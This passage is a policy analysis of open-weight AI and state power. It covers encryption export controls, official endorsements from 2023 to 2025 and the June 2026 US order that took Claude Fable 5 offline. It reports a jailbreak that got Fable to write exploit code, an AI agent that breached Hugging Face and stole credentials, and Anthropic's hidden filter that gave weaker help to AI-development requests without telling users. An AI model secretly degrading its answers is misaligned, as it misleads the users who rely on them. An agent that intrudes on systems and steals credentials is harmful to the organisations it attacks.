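Commercial pressure probably explains why the government relaxed its controls on encryption. American companies could import encryption software but could not freely export it, which Zimmermann said harmed American industry. *A Milestone in Encryption Control* argues that the government dropped key escrow, the policy behind Clipper, because the industry persuaded it that escrow would hold back the worldwide growth of American technology companies. The article treats the question as open and concerns escrow, but its argument also fits export controls. By the end of the decade,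 according to New America's *With Encryption Once Again under threat*, policymakers had endorsed strong encryption for economic reasons as well as for security and civil liberties. The ease of copying software strengthened the commercial case, because officials could have justified the lost sales on security grounds if the controls had really kept encryption from foreign adversaries.

The history supports the capture claim, with two reservations. First, a government can keep up a failing control for a long time, and meanwhile most people use whatever software their suppliers can legally ship. Second, a government that wanted to stop the release of frontier models would have only a few organisations to threaten. PGP was different because Zimmermann wrote it from published research, and he told the Senate that somebody else would have done it if he hadn't. The investigation put him at risk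 but could not have stopped another programmer from writing similar software.

### Why a longer key beats a bigger budget

Encryption lets a citizen with a cheap computer keep a secret from the NSA. This also seems to support the matching claim, but the secrecy depends on arithmetic that does not apply to AI.

A key is a number, and an attacker who knows no shortcut has to try every possible one. Each added bit doubles the number of possible keys. The Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government had approved in the 1970s, used 56 bits, giving about 72 quadrillion keys. In 1993 Michael Wiener of Northern Telecom designed a machine to search them. Zimmermann told the Senate that a $1 million version would find a key in three and a half hours on average, a $10 million version in 21 minutes and a $100 million version in two minutes.

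Wiener never built his machine, but in 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, built a smaller one for under $250,000. It tested about 90 billion keys a second and found a DES key in 56 hours. Trying every key would have taken about nine days.

Moving from a 56-bit key to a 128-bit key multiplies the attacker's work by 2^72, or about 4.7 billion trillion. The 1998 machine would need 120 billion billion years to try every key. A billion such machines, costing roughly $250 trillion, would still need 120 billion years, more than eight times the age of the universe. The user needs a key nine bytes longer and a cipher designed for it, which add almost no work for an ordinary computer.

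A large budget therefore helps the attacker very little. Spending a hundred times as much makes the search a hundred times faster, but adding seven bits to the key multiplies the work by 128, because each bit doubles it. The tax ministry in the earlier example had a thousand machines to the reporter's one. If the ministry were trying to guess the reporter's key, ten more bits would cancel that advantage.

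The same thousand machines give the ministry a far greater advantage when both sides run a language model, because the reporter has no equivalent of the longer key. More compute can also improve the answers. Suppose both sides use identical weights, each try has a one percent chance of finding a hidden bank account in a set of records, the tries are independent, and anyone can check whether an answer is right. With ten tries, the reporter has about a 10 percent chance of finding the account, while the ministry, with 10,000 tries, is practically certain to find it.

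An institution's advantage in compute has limits. Repeated tries help less if the model keeps making the same mistake or if nobody can tell a good answer from a bad one. Extra compute doesn't help with a task that a home machine already does well, such as translating a letter. Some defensive uses of AI could resemble encryption. If a model helps a programmer prove that software lacks a certain kind of flaw, an attacker with a thousand times the compute still won't find that flaw. But where a citizen and an institution compete to read, search or persuade, publishing the weights leaves the institution's advantage intact. It can also give the institution a capability it lacked. In 1995 the FBI had no adequate machine to listen to all those calls, and police can use an open-weight model as well as dissidents can.

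### When someone finds a shortcut

Each extra bit in a key doubles the attacker's work only if the attacker has to guess the key. A mathematical discovery can help an attacker more than any amount of spending on computers. An attack that reduces a 128-bit cipher to the strength of a 64-bit one removes 64 doublings, which makes the search about 18 billion billion times easier.

AI has begun to make such discoveries. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reported that its researchers and an AI model had seriously weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers. They also improved an attack on a cut-down version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither finding affected any system in use.

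On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics and have always been there. The companies said that the public faced no immediate threat and that the newer US standards, designed to resist quantum computers, were unaffected. They are moving their own systems to those standards by the middle of 2027.

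Both companies told the US government promptly and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They are withholding their methods and have not named the affected algorithms. This is reasonable, since publishing the attack would help thieves before most users could protect themselves. But it means that two companies and one government know which algorithms are weak, while everyone else has to take their advice. Encryption protects a citizen from a richer opponent only if that opponent has no better mathematics, which in this case came from closed frontier models.

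The new standards are a public remedy. Anyone can adopt them and get the same protection as a bank. But the standards cannot protect messages that somebody else has already recorded. If the cipher used for those messages is later broken, their owner cannot recall the copies, just as a developer cannot recall downloaded weights.

### Whether weights are speech

Bernstein and Junger are the natural precedents to cite against a US government ban on publishing weights. However, the Bernstein opinion was withdrawn, and its reasoning also fits weights badly. It relied on the fact that people write and read source code, whereas nobody writes weights or reads them as text. Snuffle fitted on four pages, while a model with a hundred billion weights, printed in hexadecimal at 3,000 characters a page, would fill about 130 million. Weights look more like object code, on which the Ninth Circuit expressly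 gave no opinion, and the judges added that much software is surely not expressive.

Junger offers more support for treating weights as speech. The Sixth Circuit refused to deny protection to code merely because it has a function, and a developer could argue that researchers publish weights to share results that other researchers then study. But Nelson's point about encryption is even stronger for models, since nearly everyone who downloads one wants to run it. A court could reasonably rule either way. Even if it ruled that weights were speech, the government could still restrict them by proving a serious danger, which would be easier for a model that helps people make weapons than for a program that encrypts email.

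Both cases also concerned the right to publish, so a First Amendment victory would protect a developer who wanted to release weights but would not require a company to release any. The Bernstein majority suggested that encryption controls might also violate the rights of people who would use the software, including their right to speak anonymously, but it did not decide that question.

Montana's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) tries to protect users directly. It covers the private ownership and lawful use of "computational resources", which include hardware, software, cryptography and machine learning. A government restriction that infringes the rights to property and free expression must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling government interest, which the act defines as one of the highest order that the government cannot serve by less restrictive means. If a Montana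 county banned residents from running large models at home, a resident could use the act to demand that justification.

The act names several interests that qualify, including preventing fraud, protecting people from harmful deepfakes and stopping data centres from becoming a nuisance to their neighbours. It also requires a written risk management policy from anyone who uses AI to control critical infrastructure. The bill's original title called for shutdown capabilities instead.

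Montana's act protects less than its name suggests. It covers only lawful purposes, so its reach depends largely on what other laws forbid. It leaves intellectual property law unchanged, so a developer can still enforce a restrictive licence on its weights. It binds only the state and its local governments, not companies, so it does not support the monopoly claim. It expressly leaves federal law in force, so it offers no defence against a measure like the export controls that the federal government imposed on Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Legislators in New Hampshire and Ohio have proposed similar measures, but a state cannot exempt its residents from federal law.

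## Government endorsements of open weights, 2023 to 2025

Between 2023 and 2025 the US government mostly supported open-weight AI, under a Democratic president and then a Republican one, whereas in the 1990s it had tried to stop strong encryption from spreading. British and European authorities were broadly supportive too. But a government can favour open weights without accepting the capture claim. Officials mostly wanted open weights as a check on dominant companies or foreign rivals, and seldom discussed whether citizens might need protection from the government itself.

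### Competition authorities and start-ups

In May 2023, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) began reviewing foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other companies build products. That September it published *AI Foundation Models* (2023), which proposed principles for the market, including diversity. The law firm Burges Salmon summarises that principle as meaning that customers should have a variety of models to choose from, and that both open and closed models should advance what the technology can do. The CMA therefore wanted strong open models to exist but didn't prefer them to closed ones.

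In April 2024 the CMA's chief executive said in a press release that the agency had started out curious and now had "real concerns". It feared three abuses of corporate power: firms would withhold chips, data and other inputs from competitors, incumbents would steer customers towards their own models, and partnerships among the largest companies would entrench them.

American officials were more supportive. On 10 July 2024, technology staff at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, published a post on open-weight models. Andy Jung of the think tank TechFreedom quoted its main points in *Comments of Andy Jung, TechFreedom, at the FTC Open Commission Meeting* (2024). The staff wrote that open weights could increase competition, widen consumer choice and cut costs, and that running models on people's own devices could improve privacy. They also warned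 that cheaper AI would help spammers and scammers. Jung wanted the FTC to address those harms using its existing powers over unfair and deceptive practices, instead of having states license models.

Two weeks later, Lina Khan, then chair of the FTC, made the case to founders at the start-up investor Y Combinator. In *Remarks by Chair Lina M. Khan* (2024), she said open weights could free start-ups from "the arbitrary whims of closed developers and cloud gatekeepers". She gave a sudden rise in the price of access as an example.

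This is the monopoly claim, and Khan saw how it could fail. She warned of "open-first, closed-later" companies, which use openness to attract developers, grow with their help, and then close once the developers are locked in. Her example was Meta, which had let outsiders build apps on Facebook and later, according to an FTC lawsuit, cut off those that challenged it. Meta was also the leading American publisher of open weights at the time. Khan added that a licence can let people download a model but forbid them to compete with its maker. Her concern was for companies that build products, and citizens would benefit mainly as their customers.

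### The March 2024 letter and the marginal-risk test

The most thorough official study came from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department. President Biden ordered the study of powerful models with widely available weights in October 2023. NTIA asked for public comments and received 332.

Mozilla and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, organised *Openness and Transparency in AI Provide Significant Benefits for Society* (2024), a joint letter to the commerce secretary. Twenty-three organisations and 24 academics signed it, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the National Fair Housing Alliance and free-market groups such as the R Street Institute. They agreed that open models help competition and research and make it easier for regulators, journalists and civil-rights groups to examine AI.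 In its own announcement, Mozilla (2024) accused companies that wanted more secrecy of a "clear agenda to stifle competition and limit oversight".

The Commerce Department was considering export controls on AI models, and the signatories also warned that controls on publishing weights might violate the First Amendment, citing the Junger and Bernstein encryption cases. They asked that competition, civil-rights and science agencies have a say in any decision, alongside the national security agencies. These arguments defend a developer's right to publish, but the letter does not argue that citizens might need a model their own government cannot switch off.

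The letter's most influential request was that officials judge open models by their marginal risk, meaning the harm they make possible beyond what people can already do by other means. If a propagandist could make the same fake photograph with Photoshop or a closed image generator, banning open weights would not prevent the fake. The idea came from research led by Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, who also signed the letter.

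NTIA adopted this approach in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), published on 30 July. It counted a risk as marginal only if the risk met all of these conditions:

1. It is greater for a model with open weights than for a comparable closed model.
2. It is greater than the risk from other technologies, such as search engines, or from AI models too small to count as dual-use foundation models.
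3. It comes from future releases, over and above the open models that people already have.

NTIA applied the same conditions to benefits. The test is a way to check the premise about harm, since it measures how much harm open weights actually cause.

NTIA found that no model available in mid-2024, open or closed, gave more help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons than the internet already did. It also thought open models might not add much to the problem of political deepfakes, because closed models could produce them too. The robocall that imitated Biden before the New Hampshire primary in January 2024 was made with a closed voice-cloning model.

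NTIA was surest about the harm from sexual images of children and of non-consenting adults. It concluded that open models had increased this risk beyond both closed models and older technology, because people could fine-tune them on a few pictures and generate unlimited material. But the policy it was considering applied only to models covered by Biden's order, which had at least tens of billions of weights. Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator that people used to make such images, has 860 million, so it was too small to be covered.

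The third condition compares each new release with what is already public, so every release raises the baseline for the next. If each new open model enabled 3 percent more people to carry out some attack than the model before it, no single release would look alarming, but after 24 releases the number of capable attackers would have doubled. NTIA said that the existence of unsafe models didn't make it wise to release another equally unsafe one, but the condition as written does little to catch risk that builds up gradually.

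NTIA's appendix has a better safeguard, a grid for deciding when to act on weapons risks, though NTIA offered it only as an illustration. One axis is the training a person would need to make a weapon with a model's help, from a doctorate down to none. The other is how hard the materials are to get. If someone with a specialised master's degree could make the weapon with unregulated materials from a specialist supplier, the suggested response is to restrict either the models or the materials. If it would take a doctorate, the suggested response is to restrict only the materials. Because the thresholds are absolute, a series of small increases in model capability would eventually cross one.

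### Why NTIA chose to monitor

NTIA considered three options for open weights: restricting them, monitoring them, or either leaving them alone or promoting them. It chose monitoring because it judged that the evidence could not show either that restrictions were needed or that they never would be. It recommended that the government collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and act if a risk crossed one.

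Fortune (2024) carried a report that the White House was "coming out in favor" of open-source AI. That wording is more favorable than the recommendation itself, although NTIA had encouraged this reading by describing its advice in a fact sheet as support for making the key components of powerful models widely available.

NTIA accepted outright the premise that a release cannot be undone, which makes monitoring awkward. It pointed out that the French company Mistral had released one model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls. A restriction therefore has to come before a dangerous capability reaches any open model. NTIA proposed watching the best closed models for warning signs, because open ones tend to catch up within months or years, an interval it called the "policymaking runway". If open models improve quickly, the advocates' parity premise becomes more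 plausible and officials have less time to act.

NTIA also admitted that the government lacked the capacity to monitor or respond to many of these risks, and that proof of a model's danger might come only after its release.

NTIA's main argument in favour of open weights was economic. They would take some control of the market away from a few large developers and let businesses use AI without sending their data to those developers. NTIA thought open weights would help companies that build products on the models, but were unlikely to change the advanced-model industry much. Meta alone expected to spend over $7 billion on graphics processors in 2024, while the requested budget for a proposed public research programme was $2.6 billion over six years. NTIA also warned that open weights could make the market look more competitive than it was, because many companies would offer products while a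 few firms still held most of the compute.

NTIA argued that "countries of concern" could use American open weights for military and intelligence work without buying the chips that US export controls denied them. But it also argued that if foreigners built on American models, they might use fewer models from those countries, and the United States would have more influence over global standards.

Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) object that officials still tend to treat a model as either open or closed, when it depends on many components controlled by different owners. They think technology giants can use openness to entrench themselves and adversaries can use it to save years of work. NTIA had discussed both dangers and described openness as a spectrum, but its decision concerned only the weights because Biden had asked about those.

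### Europe's exemption and the Paris statement

Of these measures, only the EU's AI Act gives publishers of open models a legal benefit. It came into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules for general-purpose models began to apply a year later. A developer that publishes a model's weights, architecture and usage information under a free and open-source licence does not have to prepare the technical documentation that the act otherwise requires for regulators and for businesses building on the model. The grounds for the exemption are research, innovation and growth in the European economy.

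The exemption is narrow. A licence that forbids commercial use does not qualify, and a developer who does qualify must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the model's training data. The act regulates finished systems separately from models, so a company that uses an open model to screen job applicants in Europe has the same duties as one that uses a closed model.

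The exemption also does not cover models with "systemic risk". The act presumes a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each word or word fragment in the data. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released a week before the act came into force, had 405 billion weights and learned from about 15.6 trillion fragments, so its training took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, nearly four times the threshold. The developer of such a model may still publish it, but must evaluate it, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The exemption therefore ends at about the size where an open model might rival the best closed ones.

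The act restrains governments by other means, banning social scoring and limiting how police may use live facial recognition, whether the system is open or closed. It does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so a European intelligence service can download the same weights as anyone else and use them for those purposes outside the act.

At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, about 60 signatories, including France, India, China and the EU, endorsed a much vaguer statement that AI should be open, inclusive, transparent and safe, among other things, and that countries should avoid market concentration. The statement was not binding and included no request for developers to publish weights. It was directed at dominant companies and the gap between rich and poor countries. China's signature suggests that endorsing "open" AI committed governments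 to little at home. The United States and Britain declined to sign.

### The American plan of July 2025

The Trump administration gave the clearest endorsement in *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which has a section headed "Encourage Open-Source and Open-Weight AI". The plan recommends better access to computing power for start-ups and academics, and help for small businesses adopting open models. It leaves each developer to decide whether to publish its model weights.

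Some of the reasoning resembles Khan's. The argument is that start-ups can use open models without depending on a closed provider, and that researchers need weights for rigorous experiments. Two months later, Gail Slater, the Justice Department's antitrust chief, said open models removed a significant barrier for new companies, according to Bloomberg Law's *Open-Source AI Models Boost Competition, DOJ Antitrust Head Says* (2025).

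The White House also wanted to beat foreign rivals. According to FedScoop (2025), the plan called for "leading open models founded on American values" and said such models had "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards. Semafor's *Trump's AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) called the support unexpected, since some officials thought China was benefiting from knowledge that Americans shared. NTIA had weighed both considerations a year earlier.

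The plan also pointed out that governments hold sensitive data they cannot send to providers of closed models. Here the state is a customer that needs protection from its suppliers. A tax ministry that runs an open model on its own machines gains the same independence from AI companies as any other user.

### Open weights as a check on the state

The competition authorities police companies, so their silence about state power is not very significant. NTIA and the White House had broader remits, so their omissions are more significant.

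NTIA came closest to an exception. It noted that companies, local governments and non-profits were using AI in housing, health care, employment and education, and said open weights let outsiders test such systems for discrimination. It linked this to civil-rights groups' long tradition of testing. It also mentioned that models might influence prison terms. But it listed local governments as one kind of AI user among several. When it discussed the privacy of running a model on one's own hardware, it gave health care and finance as examples and did not mention that the state can demand a provider's logs.

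The fullest argument about the state came from outside government, in comments to NTIA by the American Civil Liberties Union and three other groups, *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models With Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). Their examples included PATTERN, a tool the federal Bureau of Prisons uses to predict whether a prisoner will reoffend. Its makers used data on rearrests and returns to custody, which partly reflect whom the police choose to arrest. In another example, a Pennsylvania county scored families for child-welfare investigations with a tool that drew on welfare, juvenile probation and behavioural health records, so it had the most data on families who had already dealt with the authorities. The groups said that access to the data, weights and design had been integral to finding these problems.

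Requiring the government to disclose its own systems is a real check on state power, but it differs from the one advocates of the capture claim have in mind. Suppose a county fine-tunes Llama to rank families for investigation. A parent's lawyer can download Llama, but not the county's modified weights or the case files used to train them. A law requiring the county to open its system to auditors would help the parent, and would help just as much if the county had used a closed model. The four groups accepted that openness alone could not solve the problem of oversight, and they opposed exempting open models from ordinary regulation.

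The Action Plan has its own partial exception, a section on free speech that said government policy should not interfere with AI systems' freedom of expression. But on the same day, Trump signed an order on the language models that federal agencies buy. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *White House Releases Action Plan Outlining America's Path to Global AI Leadership*, agencies were to favour models built for truth-seeking and "ideological neutrality". The order covers only government purchases, and customers are entitled to preferences. But officials would have to decide what counts as neutral, and a developer that wants federal contracts has a reason to please them. The White House did not present open weights as a remedy for that kind of pressure.

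The pattern holds, with exceptions that mostly concern auditing or the right to publish. None of these governments recommended open weights as a way for citizens to keep using an AI model that their own government wanted to withdraw.

### What an endorsement is worth

Most of these endorsements were advisory and therefore easy to withdraw. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on 20 January 2025, less than six months after NTIA delivered the report the order called for. The FTC staff post disappeared from the agency's website that September, according to Gizmodo's *FTC Disappears Lina Khan's Thoughts on AI*, which drew on reporting by Wired. Gizmodo found the removal odd because the administration had just endorsed open weights in much the same language.

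The policy of supporting open weights survived the change of president better than the documents that set it out. Khan and Slater, appointed by presidents of opposing parties, gave nearly the same reason for it. That is some evidence of a consensus, but neither speech gave developers any legal rights. A company that had spent heavily on training a model because it expected to be allowed to publish it could not have enforced the Action Plan in court. The European exemption is more secure because changing it takes new legislation, though it only reduces paperwork.

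NTIA had also wanted the government to be able to require licences before release, ban the publication of certain weights, or even stop a developer from offering a model as a hosted service. It suggested that existing export-control law might provide this authority.

A government's reasons for endorsing open weights affect how long the endorsement is likely to last. A government that supports open weights because they weaken its rivals has good reason to change its mind if it decides they help those rivals, and Washington was debating a ban within a year of the Action Plan. If the aim had been to limit the government's own power, a stronger China would not have been a reason to abandon it, although officials might still have done so.

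Friendly policy can nevertheless have lasting effects, because models that developers publish while it holds stay in circulation after the government changes its mind.

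## The US order that took Claude Fable 5 offline in June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and late that evening Anthropic cut off access to both models for every customer, including Americans. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, called the order the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model. Until then, people who made the capture claim had argued mostly from the history of encryption or from what a government might one day do.

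### Three days on sale

Anthropic had launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to a small group of organisations that defend important computer systems, through a programme called Project Glasswing. It released Fable 5 to everyone, but with filters. When smaller AI systems called classifiers detected a request about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user got a notice. Anthropic expected this to happen in fewer than 5 percent of sessions.

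Anyone who got past the classifiers, which is called jailbreaking, might be able to use the hacking abilities they blocked. Researchers at Amazon found a way to make Fable identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Officials learned of the researchers' report. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, an official told Axios that the administration had first tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release.

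The order arrived at 5:21pm on a Friday. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model anywhere in the world. He threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

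Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody. The company said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it understood the government was worried about a jailbreak, but had received only verbal evidence of a narrow one. Developers found automated work stopped midway, and companies rushed to switch to rival models, including cheaper Chinese ones, according to Axios' *Scoop*.

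### Whether answering a prompt is an export

Lutnick had used an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice that one company now needs a licence for a certain kind of export. These letters can be issued quickly. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that they do not need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. S&P Global (2026) reported that this letter had not gone through interagency review.

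Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds in the letter. A 2018 statute authorises interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A regulation also lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The second ground fits the order badly because the order applied to foreigners of every nationality, so Anthropic would have needed a licence even for routine civilian use in Canada.

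Anthropic also probably doesn't export anything when it answers a prompt. US law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. But a Fable user never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that calling the exchange a release of the technology is a considerable stretch. The Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to let the department regulate remote access.

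The government could answer that a foreign laboratory can extract a model's abilities through distillation, so giving access to the model amounts to releasing it slowly. Harvard Law Review counters that the rules on deemed exports exclude object code, even though a patient engineer can reconstruct something like the source code from it. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, was more sympathetic to the government, calling the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear.

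Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, and the government withdrew the controls a week later. The strength of the legal case mattered less to users than how quickly the order took effect. Anthropic thought the order was a mistake but complied the evening it arrived, because it risked severe penalties if it refused and turned out to be wrong.

### The objections

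Anthropic's main complaint was that the jailbreak gave users no capabilities they couldn't get from other models. The company reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration exploit. Anthropic also argued that no developer can prevent every jailbreak, so applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases. It still wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

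About 100 security specialists, including Facebook's former security chief Alex Stamos, demanded that the government reverse the ban. They wrote that it "has taken the best models away from defenders", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic won’t defend open weights*. On 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick for his evidence. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they also asked whether open-weight models still in public use had the same capability. If Anthropic's tests were right, some of them did, and the order had taken the capability only from Anthropic's customers.

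The government did have some reason for concern. Anthropic had kept its first Mythos model from the public because of what hackers might do with it. When it launched Fable, the company disclosed that Britain's AI Security Institute had made progress, in a brief test, towards a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a wide range of abilities. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Peter Girnus, a security researcher who thought Anthropic had made the government's case for it by describing its product as a munition. Kessler told the House committee that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", but he did not say what the evaluation had found.

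### The terms of return

On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, which included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). He reserved the right to change the list "at any time" (Axios, 2026, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*), and Fable stayed offline. On 30 June, after 18 days, he withdrew the controls on both models, and access began returning on 1 July.

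In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, help develop standards for future models, and report malicious activity to the government, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic also promised the government early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and computing power for government testing and research. It trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, so the restored model is slightly more restrictive than the original.

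The order proves one part of the threat premise, that the US government can cut off everyone's access to a closed model in an evening by sending one letter. There is less evidence that it will use this power against users. Nobody lost access to Fable because of anything they had written with it. The order targeted foreigners, and Americans lost access because Anthropic could not tell the two groups apart. Some observers suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic, with which it was already fighting over military contracts, but then the target would have been the company rather than its users.

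Anthropic could verify every user's nationality so that a similar order wouldn't cut off Americans' access. But the company would then have a record of who each user was, which the government could demand, and people who fear the state would probably consider that a worse arrangement.

The threat is much clearer to people outside the United States, because the order was aimed at them. An analysis from the Council on Foreign Relations compared American control over frontier models to China's control over magnets and Iran's over the Strait of Hormuz. The Japanese lab Sakana advertised a model free of "the risk of export controls", Lawfare reported, and even Palantir, an American defence contractor, recommended open-weight models to customers who wanted to "control their fate". Both companies had a commercial interest in making these claims, but a foreign business that had lost Fable halfway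 through a project already had reason to want an alternative.

### Government approval for the next models

The restrictions soon reached a second company. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that OpenAI announced on 26 June that its new model, GPT-5.6, would go first to customers cleared by the government. Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned an open launch. The administration approved a broad release in early July, according to the Center for American Progress.

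On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to share powerful models with the government up to 30 days before release. Sharing was officially voluntary, and the order ruled out turning the process into a licensing regime. But OpenAI's executives said in late June that no such process existed yet, according to a WIRED report, *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*.

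In mid-July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse in which the government and private companies are meant to find and fix software flaws together. CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) that Gold Eagle would go further, citing two people familiar with the matter who said the administration was now deciding which organisations could use the latest models. Anthropic had previously chosen the members of Project Glasswing, and OpenAI had chosen those of a similar programme, Daybreak. One of CNBC's sources said the companies would now need explicit government approval for their partners.

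A White House official denied that the government approves releases, telling CNBC that testing and meetings were voluntary and that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies". CNBC's sources for the approval requirement were anonymous, so it is reported but not established. Kessler's testimony makes it easier to believe, however. Asked how the government could make the next developer cooperate, he said companies now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". After seeing Anthropic lose its best product for 18 days, other companies may cooperate without a formal rule.

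In early August the leading companies agreed to a framework for government review of frontier models, and the White House decided not to publish it. Fortune (2026) reported that outsiders did not know which models it covered, what thresholds it used or who the "trusted partners" with early access were. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that it was still unpublished on 10 September. Companies were eager to become trusted partners but did not know how the administration picked them, according to The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist*.

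Somebody has to decide who gets a model that can break into computers, and there is a case for having elected officials make that choice instead of two companies. The secrecy is harder to defend, because a civil-liberties group or critical newspaper that officials kept off the list would have no published criteria to cite in an appeal and might not learn that it had been considered. Unlike the June order, a selective list can keep some people permanently behind others without taking away anything they already have.

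### The limits Anthropic hid from its users

Anthropic had also restricted Fable on its own initiative. In a paragraph of the 319-page safety document published with the model, Anthropic disclosed that Fable would detect requests about advanced AI development, such as building the systems used to train large models, and deliberately give weaker help. Unlike the cybersecurity filter, this restriction did not notify users when it took effect. Anthropic expected it to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, according to Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Konwinski cited this policy as an example of a provider's power over its users.

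Anthropic hid the filter because people can probe a visible one until they find a way round it, so a visible filter has to block more requests to be equally effective. The company told WIRED that a hidden one could be "targeted much more narrowly". It said its aims included stopping foreign adversaries from using Claude to improve their chips. WIRED's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* also quotes Will Brown of the open-source start-up Prime Intellect. He worried that developers would not know whether they were breaking the rules, and that secretly weakened answers could hamper outside firms that test models for safety.

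Howard had warned in 2023 that a few insiders would use the best models to extend their lead, and the policy gave him an example. He pointed out that Anthropic would keep using its strongest model for its own frontier research while sabotaging other people's research. Nathan Lambert, an open-model researcher, called the policy "appalling".

Anthropic apologised the day after launch and stopped hiding the limit. Users who trigger it now see either a refusal or a notice that a weaker model is answering. This is some evidence that customers can pressure a closed provider into changing a policy, at least when they are prominent researchers with large audiences. But they could protest only because Anthropic had disclosed the policy. Someone who got a deliberately poor answer from Fable would probably have taken it for an ordinary mistake. Anthropic also still decides which AI research Fable may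 help with.

This small episode is in one respect better evidence for the threat premise than the Commerce Department's order. Anthropic limited particular users because of the work they were doing, and some of that work would have competed with Anthropic's own.

### GLM-5.2 and the Hugging Face breach

On 13 June, the day after Fable went offline, the Chinese company Zhipu (Z.ai) launched GLM-5.2. Zhipu cited the ban as evidence that customers could not rely on American models, and its shares rose 33 percent. The company released the weights within days, according to Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*. They carried the permissive MIT licence, according to Machine Heart's *Hugging Face Funds 6‑Hour Free Compute for GLM‑5.2*.

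Business Insider put GLM-5.2 on a par with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). GLM-5.2 was therefore a respectable substitute for Fable, though not an equal one. But Anthropic and OpenAI were still selling closed models that were about as good as GLM-5.2, and most people who lost Fable could switch to one of those without buying any hardware. The June outage therefore does little to show that they needed open weights.

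A stronger case came in July from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models and datasets on its website. An AI agent had uploaded a malicious dataset that ran commands on one of the company's servers, then stolen credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. The log of the agent's activity contained more than 17,000 actions, far too many for people to read quickly.

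Hugging Face's security team tried to analyse the log with commercial frontier models. These included Claude Opus and Fable, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. The requests contained real attack commands, and the providers' safety filters blocked them because the filters could not tell an investigator from an attacker. The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines. Hugging Face said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that the AI analysis took hours instead of the usual days. None of the attacker's data, or the passwords and keys mentioned in it, left the company's systems.

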